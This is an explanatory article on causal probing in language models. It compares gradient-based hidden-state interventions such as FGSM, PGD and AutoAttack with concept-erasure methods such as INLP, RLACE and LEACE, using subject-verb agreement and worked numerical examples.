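# How Reliable Gradient-Based Interventions Are Compared with Other Causal Probing Methods

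## What causal probing is and what makes an intervention reliable

Causal probing tests which properties of a text a language model uses when it predicts words. A researcher changes how the model represents one property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, keeps the rest of the model fixed, and checks whether the predictions change. Some methods erase part of the model's internal representation, while others reflect it or swap in a piece from another sentence. Gradient-based interventions train a classifier to recognise the property, then follow the slope of the classifier's error to find the edit. With any of these methods, if the edit does less or more than the researcher intended, the resulting predictions are poor evidence of how the model normally works.

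Much of the research uses one small grammatical task, in which a model fills in a missing verb. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where [MASK] marks the missing word. The verb must agree with "boy", so "locks" is right and "lock" is wrong, even though the plural noun "keys" comes right before the gap. The model succeeds if it gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) call misleading nouns like "keys" agreement attractors in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, and Canby and colleagues reuse their collection of Wikipedia sentences.

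Subject-verb agreement is a useful task because the rule is well known and can't be applied without knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) require that a model be able to pass the test only by using the property under study. They also require that the model does pass it, since otherwise it may not use the property at all.

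### Hidden states and probes

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one with a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Each layer of the model computes new hidden states from those of the layer below, mixing in information from other tokens. The base version of BERT, an early and heavily studied model from Google, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

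The hidden state at the gap starts with no information about the boy and gains it while passing through the layers. Lasri and colleagues found that in BERT, number information moves from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the gap into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, including "locks" and "lock".

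None of the 768 numbers in a hidden state is labeled "subject number", so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model over many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from them. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results, and predict "plural" if the total passes a threshold. Other probes are small neural networks.

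Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe on BERT's hidden states for nouns and visible verbs removed nearly all uncertainty about grammatical number at every layer.

### Why reading a property does not show that the model uses it

The probe's success doesn't show that BERT picks "locks" because of the information the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the experiment's design. The researcher trains the model once, then trains the probe separately on the model's hidden states, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. High accuracy therefore shows that the hidden state encodes the property, meaning that a classifier can recover it, but not that the model uses the property, meaning that its predictions depend on it. Philosophers make the same distinction. Under Harding's "use criterion", which *Representation in large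 language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activity counts as representing something only if the system uses the information in that pattern to perform its task.

A model may well encode a property without using it. A sentence contains the grammatical number of its subject, so a hidden state that preserves much of the sentence will tend to preserve the number too, whether or not the model uses it. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) make this point about syntax in general in *What if This Modified That?*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, that information can also be left over from earlier processing in a place where no later layer uses it. They add that a probe may succeed by using something merely correlated with the property, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

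In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested directly whether models can encode a property without using it. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every sentence had a singular subject, so subject number could not help with the task. Probes trained to predict subject number from the resulting sentence vectors were right 76 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the models were trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with singular and plural subjects mixed, the probes were right 77 to 82 percent of the time.

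Part of that came from the models' initial word vectors, which already contained grammatical information from other training. But some of the effect remained when the researchers trained the word vectors from scratch. These networks were older and simpler than BERT, but *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a similar problem in transformers of up to 12 billion parameters, where a probe reads a property almost perfectly while edits along the probe's direction mostly leave the answers unchanged.

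It is safer to infer that a model doesn't use information when a probe can't read it from the hidden states. A model cannot use information that its hidden states lack, so Lasri and colleagues treat readability as necessary for use and check it before they intervene. But a probe can fail because it is too simple, so low accuracy alone doesn't establish that the information is missing.

### Editing the hidden state

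Causal probing tests whether a model uses the information in a representation by changing the representation and observing how the output changes. For the sentence about the boy, the researcher feeds the sentence to the model and stops at a chosen layer, where the hidden state at the gap encodes a singular subject. The researcher edits this vector so that it encodes a plural subject, puts it back, and lets the remaining layers run as usual, which is called completing the forward pass. The researcher then compares the probabilities of "locks" and "lock" with those from the unedited run. The sentence and the model's weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the edit.

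Changing the sentence to "the boys with the keys" would show that the output depends on the word "boy", which is already clear. Because this edit would change hidden states throughout the model, it would not show whether the representation the probe found, at that layer and position, affects the choice of verb.

The target property is the one the edit is meant to change, in this case the grammatical number of "boy". A non-target property is any property the edit should leave unchanged, such as the number of "keys". Canby and colleagues chose this pair because the form of the verb depends on the number of the subject, not on the number of the noun beside the gap.

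Which properties matter depends on the task, however. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) gives the example of "orangutans are" followed by a blank, which the model has to fill with a category that orangutans belong to. "Primates" is a good answer, and the category would be the same if the sentence began "an orangutan is a". The property that matters here is the relation between a thing and its category, and the number of the subject is irrelevant. A researcher therefore needs to specify which properties should affect the answer, and which should not, before an edit can be informative.

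Edits also differ in what they try to do to the target property. A counterfactual intervention changes its value, for example from singular to plural. Concept removal tries to delete the property, so that the hidden state no longer encodes either value. The intended result is roughly like the subject in "the sheep with the keys", which could be singular or plural. If the model relies on subject number at that point, a successful counterfactual edit to plural should make it prefer "lock". Successful removal should leave it with no grammatical basis for choosing, and its accuracy should drop.

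In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a model, reasoning that the model's performance on a task should suffer if it needs that property. Tucker and colleagues preferred counterfactual edits because these can show how a model uses a property, while removal shows only whether it does. Gradient-based interventions like those Davies and colleagues developed are counterfactual because the researcher chooses a value for the property and tries to change the property to that value.

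The word "counterfactual" is used a little loosely here. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that in the formal theory of causation, a counterfactual means re-running the same case with the same random factors, while these experiments only replace one vector with another. Strictly, they are interventions. The looser usage is now common, and nothing in the experiments depends on it.

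### What "reliable" has to cover

An edit can give a false positive when it changes the output and a false negative when it doesn't. Suppose two models read "the boy with the key" and both correctly fill the gap with "locks". Model A makes the verb agree with the subject. Model B uses a cruder rule and makes it agree with the nearest noun, which here happens to give the right verb. A researcher who doesn't know which rule either model uses edits the hidden state at the gap in each, intending to make the subject plural.

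In model A, the edit is too weak. It moves the vector only slightly, so the remaining layers still receive a singular subject and A still gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The researcher concludes that A does not use subject number, although A relies on it entirely. In model B, the edit changes too much. The probe used to make it was trained on sentences where the subject and the nearest noun usually had the same number, so the edit makes "key" plural as well as "boy". B switches to "lock", and the researcher wrongly concludes that B uses subject number.

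The researcher can't detect either mistake from the outputs. With "keys" in the sentence, B would have chosen "lock" before any edit, so an ordinary grammar test would have exposed it. But a model that uses both nouns, relying mostly on the subject, could pass that test and still mislead the researcher in the same way.

A reliable intervention changes the target property and leaves other properties alone. Canby and colleagues call these requirements completeness and selectivity. Either is easy to achieve alone, but achieving both is difficult. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, and replacing the whole hidden state with one from a sentence about several boys would change the subject's number along with everything else. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, expect a trade-off because a more powerful intervention may also do more damage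 to other properties. It then becomes harder to tell whether the target property or the damage caused a change in behaviour. Checking either requirement takes evidence about the edited hidden state itself, which Canby and colleagues get from separately trained probes that were not used to make the edit.

A change in behaviour is weak evidence on its own, since almost any large enough disturbance will produce one. The model's behaviour should change in the way that the causal account of the task predicts. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is" because its subject is the skater. If an edit makes the hidden state at the gap encode a position inside the clause about the officers, a model that follows English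 grammar should shift towards "are". An edit that encodes a position outside that clause should shift it towards "is". In the example of the boy and the keys, changing the number of "boy" should flip the verb, but changing the number of "keys" should have no effect.

A researcher who judges an edit good because it changed the model's predictions is assuming that the model uses the property, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. This is less of a problem with subject-verb agreement, because a model that gets the verb right must use number somewhere, though not necessarily at the layer and position the researcher edited. Unchanged predictions are also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues warn that a second copy of the information, or another route through the model, may keep the output the same even after a good edit.

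The result of an intervention can depend on the probe, the layer and the part of the hidden state that is edited. A probe learns its own boundary between singular and plural, and Khorasani and colleagues caution that this boundary may not match the way the model encodes the property, so a conclusion reached with one probe may not hold with another. Ravfogel and colleagues found that every layer of the BERT models they studied encoded the boundaries of relative clauses, but that only the middle layers used them as English grammar requires. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number in separate parts of the hidden state for nouns and for verbs, so the location of the edit matters even within a single layer.

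Barez and colleagues ask researchers to repeat their probing measurements with different random seeds and data splits. Varying the task or the whole model takes more work. Canby and colleagues compared interventions on five models but only on the agreement task, with one property that matters to the task and one that does not, each with two values. They chose this task for its simplicity and suggest next trying tasks with several causal properties, or with properties that have many values.

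## How to build a gradient-based intervention

A gradient-based intervention (GBI) is an adversarial attack on a probe. Adversarial attacks come from research on image classifiers, where a small, calculated change to an image makes the classifier give it the wrong label. In causal probing, the researcher changes a hidden state instead of an image, and the "wrong" label is the property value the researcher wants the model to use.

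Take "the boy with the key ___ the door". To make the subject plural inside the model, a researcher would:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the gap in the sentence.
2. Train the interventional probe to predict the subject's number from hidden states at that layer and position.
3. Run the model on the test sentence up to the chosen layer and set the target value, here plural.
4. Compute the probe's loss for "plural", which is high while the probe still classifies the subject as singular, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the hidden state.
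5. Move the hidden state against the gradient, which lowers the loss, and stop at the perturbation budget ε.
6. Put the edited hidden state back and let the remaining layers run.

The gradient has one entry for each coordinate of the hidden state, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. Training a probe also uses gradients, but it uses them to update the probe's weights, while the intervention keeps the weights of both the probe and the model fixed and changes only the hidden state.

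Davies and colleagues made their edits in the last layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model. In that layer, the probabilities for the missing word depend only on the hidden state at the gap, so no other token can supply the information the edit was meant to change. An edit at an earlier layer tests more of the model's computation, but later layers can then use information from tokens the researcher didn't edit. Canby and colleagues edited the hidden state at the gap in every layer.

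The probes in both studies were small neural networks. Canby and colleagues tried one to three hidden layers with 64 to 1,024 units each and kept the version that was most accurate on held-out sentences. Davies and colleagues used two hidden layers of 768 units. They studied relations between words, such as the relation between a thing and its category, so their probe's input was two hidden states joined end to end, one from the gap and one from a candidate word. They attacked the whole 1,536-number vector but put only the gap's half back into the model. Some of the change that altered the probe's output may therefore have been in the half they discarded.

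### One step: FGSM

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. It takes a single step and uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(h, t))

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the edited one, t is the target value and L(h, t) is the probe's loss for that value. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as one step of gradient descent towards the point within ε of the original that has the lowest loss for the target.

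Many papers print a plus sign in this formula. Goodfellow and colleagues do so because their L is the loss for the correct label, which an attacker wants to raise. Davies and colleagues print a plus sign beside the target label, although their text describes a step that minimises the target's loss. Coding their formula as printed would push the hidden state away from the target. Canby and colleagues also print a plus sign, beside a label they call y. If y is the original value, their formula is right for a property with two values, because raising the loss for "singular" moves the hidden state in the same direction as lowering the loss for "plural". With three or more values, the two steps can differ, because moving away from one value doesn't determine which value replaces it. In the arithmetic below, L is always the loss for the target value, so the step has a minus sign.

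Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), and a linear probe for "plural" has weights w = (−2, 1, 0.5). Multiplying and adding gives the probe's raw score, or logit:

(−2 × 0.6) + (1 × −0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1) = −1.35

The logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.35), or about 0.21, so the probe classifies the subject as singular. The gradient of the loss for "plural" is −(1 − 0.21) times the weights, or about (1.59, −0.79, −0.40). With ε = 0.5, FGSM subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate, where the gradient is positive, and adds 0.5 to the other two, where it is negative. This gives h′ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with a logit of 0.40 and a probability of "plural" of about 0.60. A step with the wrong sign would give (1.1, −0.7, −0.4), with a logit of −3.10 and a probability of about 0.04.

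FGSM always moves a linear probe's logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 3.5 here, so the logit rose by 1.75. The label flips once ε exceeds 1.35/3.5, or about 0.386. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact in this case, so no other edit within the same ε limit moves the logit further.

### Many steps: PGD and AutoAttack

When the probe is a neural network, its gradient changes as the hidden state moves, so one large step can miss its target. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard strong attack on image classifiers. After each step, PGD projects the result back into the ε-ball, the set of points that differ from the original by at most ε in every coordinate. It does this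 by clipping any coordinate that has moved too far. If ε is 0.5 and a coordinate is 0.53 from its starting value, PGD moves it back to 0.5 from that value.

In the three-number example, PGD with steps of 0.05 raises the logit by 0.175 each time. The label flips on the eighth step. The tenth reaches the point FGSM reached in one step, and clipping keeps the hidden state there. Extra steps don't help against a linear probe, because the signs of its gradient never change.

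Davies and colleagues tried between 20 and 100 steps of several sizes and settled on 40 steps of ε/10, which add up to four times the distance from the centre of the box to its edge. Canby and colleagues also used 40 steps. Mądry and colleagues had found that the loss levels off after a few steps on image classifiers. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were nearly identical, but the end points were far apart and the edits were nearly at right angles to each other. If probes on hidden states behave the same way, two PGD runs could reach similar probe losses but give the model very different vectors. Repeating the edit from several starting points would show whether the model's response depends on the starting point.

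*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes many failed attacks to a fixed step size. Its Auto-PGD method begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the result, or if the best result has stalled.

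AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, which use different loss functions, with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. In Croce and Hein's tests on more than 50 image classifiers, it nearly always found more errors than the classifiers' developers had reported. It is still a popular benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

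AutoAttack has to be adapted before it can edit grammatical number, because one of its loss functions compares the classifier's top score with its third- and fourth-highest scores, and a probe for singular and plural has only two scores. Canby and colleagues list Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack as the parts of their version. AutoAttack is only partly gradient-based, because Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the classifier repeatedly, up to 5,000 times in this setup.

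Croce and Hein also found a numerical problem that affects the choice between the plus and minus forms, which are mathematically equivalent for a two-valued property. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that label's loss can round to zero, and the attack stalls. An edit that tries to raise the loss for "singular" can therefore fail on the sentences where the probe is most confident. Lowering the loss for "plural" avoids this because that gradient is largest when the probability of "plural" is near zero.

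### How large an edit ε allows

The budget ε limits the change to each coordinate, not the total change. If all d coordinates of a hidden state move by ε, the Euclidean length of the edit is ε√d. An ε of 0.112 therefore allows an edit of length up to 3.1 in BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and up to 7.2 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. FGSM's edit has the maximum length whenever no entry of the gradient is exactly zero.

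The effect on a probe grows even faster with dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the shift in a linear classifier's logit is ε times the number of dimensions times the average absolute weight. If a probe on BERT had an average absolute weight of 0.05, changing each coordinate by at most ε = 0.112 could move its logit by 4.3, enough to raise the probability of "plural" from 10 percent to 89 percent.

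How large an edit is depends on the length of the hidden state it changes. An edit of length 3.1 is about a fifth as long as a hidden state of length 15, but only 2 percent as long as one of length 150. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect when they trained networks to withstand FGSM edits to their hidden layers. When the hidden values had no upper limit, training made them very large, so the edits were small by comparison. The same ε can therefore be a large edit in one model or layer and a small one in another, so a published ε means little without the typical length or spread of the hidden states at that layer.

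Researchers set ε by experiment. Davies and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. They chose 0.1 because even random changes considerably damaged the model's performance at 0.3, while only a few test predictions changed below 0.1. Random edits are a useful control because adding or subtracting ε at random in every coordinate gives an edit exactly as long as FGSM's. If the random edit changes the model's behaviour as much as FGSM's does, the size of the edit may fully explain the effect. Canby and colleagues tested 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5.0 and compared them using independent probes.

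Because FGSM limits each coordinate separately, it moves them all the same distance, regardless of their weights. In the worked example, it moved the third coordinate, with a weight of 0.5, as far as the first, with a weight of −2. The shortest edit that reaches the probe's boundary is proportional to the weights. It is about (−0.51, 0.26, 0.13), with a length of 0.59, compared with 0.67 for the signed edit that just reaches the boundary. In 768 dimensions, the difference in length can be much larger. If a few coordinates carry nearly all of the probe's weight, FGSM still moves all the others by the full ε, and the model may be using those for something else.

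Another option is to fix the probe's output instead of the maximum size of the edit. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates the smallest edit that brings a logistic probe to a chosen probability, such as 0.9999. A probe this simple has an exact formula for this edit, so the calculation needs no repeated steps. RAPTOR can also skip layers where the probe's accuracy is too low to trust. But a probability close to 1 can require a large edit. In the three-number example, reaching 0.9999 takes an edit of length 4.6, about seven times the length of the original hidden state.

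### From image generators to language models

Davies and colleagues took the idea from *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017). That paper attacks an image generator in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Kos and colleagues froze the generator and trained a classifier to recognise digits from the compressed vectors. They then altered the input picture until the classifier predicted a different digit, and looked at the picture the decoder produced. Davies and colleagues treat a language model the same way, with the layers up to the edit as the encoder and the rest as the decoder.

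Kos and colleagues altered the picture, which changed the compressed vector only indirectly. They mainly used an optimiser that balanced the classifier's loss against the distance from the original picture, and put their FGSM results in an appendix. Davies and colleagues instead changed the hidden state directly, within a fixed limit. An altered picture may look odd, but its vector still comes from the encoder, whereas a direct edit can create a hidden state that no sentence would produce.

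The attack on the image generator also had a weakness that matters for causal probing. On handwritten digits, the classifier reported the target digit every time, but many of the rebuilt pictures did not show that digit. Kos and colleagues concluded that the classifier was easier to fool than the generator, and noted that the classifier sometimes gave confident wrong answers for vectors far from its training data. The attack worked much better when they dropped the classifier and aimed for the average vector of real pictures of the target digit. With zero as the target, almost every picture then came out as a zero.

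In 2021, Tucker and colleagues used gradient descent to edit a language model's hidden states, with no limit on the size of the edit. They ran the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive steps. The probe predicted how far apart words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, so the edit targeted a whole sentence structure instead of a single label. For example, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" takes "were" if the boy and the dog are a joint subject, and "was" if the dog is the subject of a new clause.

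Tucker and colleagues argue that this is not really an adversarial attack, because both structures are valid readings of the sentence and the edit only guides the model from one to the other. Davies and colleagues reply that the procedure is equivalent to an unconstrained targeted attack, which risks indiscriminate damage to the hidden state. They seem right about the risk, because a reading can be valid even if the edited vector is nothing like the one the model would produce for that reading.

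How much the missing limit matters depends partly on the loss. A loss on word distances reaches its minimum when the predicted distances match the target tree, so gradient descent can stop there. The usual loss for a label such as "plural" keeps falling as the logit grows and never reaches a minimum, so an unlimited edit can keep changing the hidden state long after the label has flipped.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

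A GBI works with any probe that has a usable gradient, and the choice of probe affects the edit as much as the choice of attack. With a linear probe, FGSM adds the same vector to every hidden state it makes plural and subtracts it from every one it makes singular. With a neural network probe, the direction of the edit depends on the hidden state, so two sentences about boys can receive different edits. This matters if the model encodes grammatical number differently in different contexts.

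Davies and colleagues suggest trying both linear and nonlinear probes. If the model stores a property along fixed directions, edits from a linear probe should affect it about as much as edits from a nonlinear one. Tucker and colleagues found that their two- and three-layer probes worked better than their linear one. But if a flexible probe relies on patterns that the model never uses, edits based on its gradient will change those patterns too.

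The type of probe can also make methods harder to compare. Canby and colleagues used neural networks as probes for their GBIs and linear probes for the methods that erase or reflect part of the hidden state. A difference in reliability between the two groups could therefore come from the probe or from how each method edits the hidden state.

A probe's gradient gives the direction that changes the probe's output fastest, whatever the probe's architecture, but the model's later layers may respond to a different direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the gradient of a probe's score as one of seven ways to push a model towards correct answers. In these small tests, the model's outputs changed, but not in the intended way. Khorasani and colleagues avoid the mismatch by taking the gradient from the model's own output.

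### Limiting the damage to other properties

FGSM and PGD do not protect non-target properties. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantees of some erasure methods, which remove what a linear probe can detect while preserving the distances between hidden states as well as possible. The budget ε does limit the change in any other linear probe's logit to at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of that probe's weights. But the same bound applies to the target probe, so a budget large enough to make the subject plural will often be large enough to change another property.

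In the three-number example, suppose a second linear probe detects whether the noun beside the gap, "key", is plural, and its weights are (−1, 1, 0). On the original hidden state its logit is −0.8, a probability of 0.31, so it correctly classifies "key" as singular. After the FGSM edit that made "boy" plural, its logit is 0.2, a probability of 0.55, so the edit has made both nouns plural, although the researcher meant to change only "boy".

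We can require the second logit to stay the same. With ε = 0.5, the best remaining edit gives (0.1, −0.7, 0.6). The probe for "key" stays at −0.8, but the probe for "boy" only reaches −0.6, which is still singular. Flipping the subject's number without changing the neighbour's takes a budget above 0.9, more than double the 0.386 needed without this constraint. The larger edit could also disturb unchecked properties more.

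Davies and colleagues suggest a softer version, left to future work, that would add a penalty to the loss whenever the edit changes the output of a probe for a non-target property. They also mention interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's output and could keep the edited hidden state in a region where the other probes' outputs are guaranteed not to change. Either approach would protect only properties that have a probe, and only as far as that probe detects them. The researcher would also need different probes to check the result, since the edit would have been optimised to satisfy the first set.

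Recent work on steering, which edits hidden states to control what a model writes, uses related ideas. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) follows the gradient of one neural-network classifier trained on several attributes at once, and checks the edits with another classifier not used to compute them. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that this approach is tied to the attributes the classifier was trained on. It also describes MAT-Steer, which reduces conflicts by encouraging the edits for different attributes to be perpendicular.

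Other researchers try to keep edits close to hidden states that real inputs produce. One way is to add a second penalty for implausible results. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes searches that lower a classifier's loss while penalising distance from the original, and one variant also penalises implausibility. These searches edit the classifier's inputs, but the same objective could apply to a hidden state.

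Several steering methods from 2026 follow a curved path through the hidden states instead of a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows why this can help, using a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. The edit is meant to move the curve's centre from 300 towards 700. A straight-line edit makes the predictions much too spread out by the time the centre reaches 500, while an edit along a path fitted to real hidden states preserves the curve's shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar advantage on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a neural network to learn a curved surface and follows it without needing labels. *Curveball Steering* (2026) makes the edit in a compressed nonlinear space, so its size and direction in the original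 space depend on the starting point.

These methods follow a path through realistic hidden states, which makes the model less likely to receive a vector unlike anything it normally processes. Unlike the penalty on other probes, they don't address selectivity, because a realistic hidden state can still have the wrong value for a non-target property.

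## Alternatives that erase, reflect or swap representations

In most alternatives to GBIs, the researcher chooses which part of the hidden state to edit before editing, by using training sentences to find a direction, or several directions (a subspace), that carries the target property. The researcher then deletes, flips or replaces that part of each hidden state.

### INLP: deleting what linear probes use

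A linear probe's logit depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weight vector w. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), subtracts that part:

h_N = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the running example, h = (0.6, −0.2, 0.1) and w = (−2, 1, 0.5), so w·h is −1.35 and w·w is 5.25. The part of h along w is about (0.514, −0.257, −0.129). Subtracting it leaves about (0.086, 0.057, 0.229). This vector has a logit of 0, so the probability of "plural" is 0.5. The vectors with a logit of 0 make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name. The subtraction is also the shortest edit that reaches the probe's boundary, and its length is the 0.59 calculated earlier.

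One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often recover the property from other directions. INLP therefore repeats the process:

1. Train a linear probe on labelled hidden states.
2. Project all the hidden states onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Train a new probe on the projected hidden states and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

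Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a single matrix can do all the projections. The number of rounds sets the strength of the edit. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension.

INLP needs only labelled hidden states, but it assumes the model encodes the property linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender associations from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

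INLP doesn't protect non-target properties either. The earlier example had a second probe for the number of "key", with weights (−1, 1, 0). Because the two probes' weight vectors point in similar directions, projecting out the number of "boy" also moves the second probe's logit from −0.8 to −0.03, removing nearly all the evidence that "key" is singular.

### RLACE: searching for the right directions to delete

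The best direction for predicting a property may not be the best one to delete. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is a signal (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) plus noise of +3 or −3, and the second is the same noise alone. Plural subjects give (4, 3) or (−2, −3), and singular subjects give (2, 3) or (−4, −3).

The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise. When INLP deletes that direction, both coordinates become the average of the original two: 3.5 or −2.5 for plural subjects, and 2.5 or −3.5 for singular ones. A new probe can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so INLP deletes a second direction, which leaves nothing. Deleting only the first coordinate would have removed the subject's number and kept the noise, which could be an important property in a real model.

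In this example, the first coordinate is the direction from the average singular hidden state to the average plural one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this choice on gender in word vectors. A single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

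Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the probe is a linear regression. Their own method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), searches directly for the directions to delete. It treats the search as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y, θ·Px)

Here x is a hidden state, y is its label, θ is the probe's weights and P is a projection that deletes k directions. Training alternates between changing θ to lower the probe's loss and changing P to raise it. At the solution, P deletes the k directions whose removal most raises the lowest loss a probe can reach.

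The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, which makes this game hard to solve directly. RLACE therefore allows P to be any weighted average of valid projections. After each gradient step, it moves P back to the nearest matrix in that larger set.

RLACE needs the same labelled hidden states as INLP, and k sets its strength. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest k that maximises the probe's loss. In theory, one direction can be enough for a two-valued property, but the search doesn't always find it. Canby and colleagues tried values of k up to 40 on BERT's last layer and got their most reliable result with 33.

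### LEACE: erasing linear information with a formula

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with an exact formula. It aims for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

The paper proves that a set of hidden states has this property exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the target property. One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear predictor can't do better on the real hidden states than it would if each one were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are all equal, the predictor can't tell the classes apart.

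Many edits make the averages equal. The second result is that LEACE makes the smallest such edit, measured by mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply the hidden state by a matrix and add a constant. The formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The steps are as follows:

1. Subtract the average hidden state, μ.
2. Multiply by W, which whitens the data: it rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction.
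3. Use P to keep only the part that correlates with the target property.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

In the two-coordinate example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the second. For both singular and plural subjects, the hidden state becomes either (3, 3) or (−3, −3). This removes the signal and keeps the noise in both coordinates, with a mean squared change of 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the singular and plural averages equal, but with a mean squared change of 10.

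LEACE needs labelled hidden states to calculate averages and covariances, and it has no strength setting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued property. It removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the labels better than by guessing.

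The theorem covers convex losses, which don't include accuracy, so it guarantees less than the phrase "perfect linear concept erasure" in the paper's title might suggest. Suppose that along some direction plural subjects have the values 1, 1 and −2, and singular subjects have −1, −1 and 2. Both averages are zero, so the theorem's condition holds, yet the rule "plural if positive" is right in four cases out of six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier's scores rank one class above another.

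The guarantee also applies to the hidden states as a whole, not to every group within them. *Null It Out* gives the example of a set of biographies where a linear classifier can't predict gender overall but still can among the nurses. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

One experiment in *LEACE* shows that the choice of eraser can change a conclusion about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. The researchers removed this information from one layer at a time and measured the damage to word prediction. With INLP, the damage was greatest at layer 6. With LEACE, it was greatest at layer 11, and there was little damage before layer 8. LEACE's result is easier to trust because INLP removed many more dimensions.

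The second experiment erased part of speech from every layer of larger models, from first to last, because an edit to one layer changes the hidden states in the next. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method called SAL can also achieve linear guardedness, but it ignores correlations between coordinates and did much more damage, raising the loss to 3.24. Deleting random directions had no effect.

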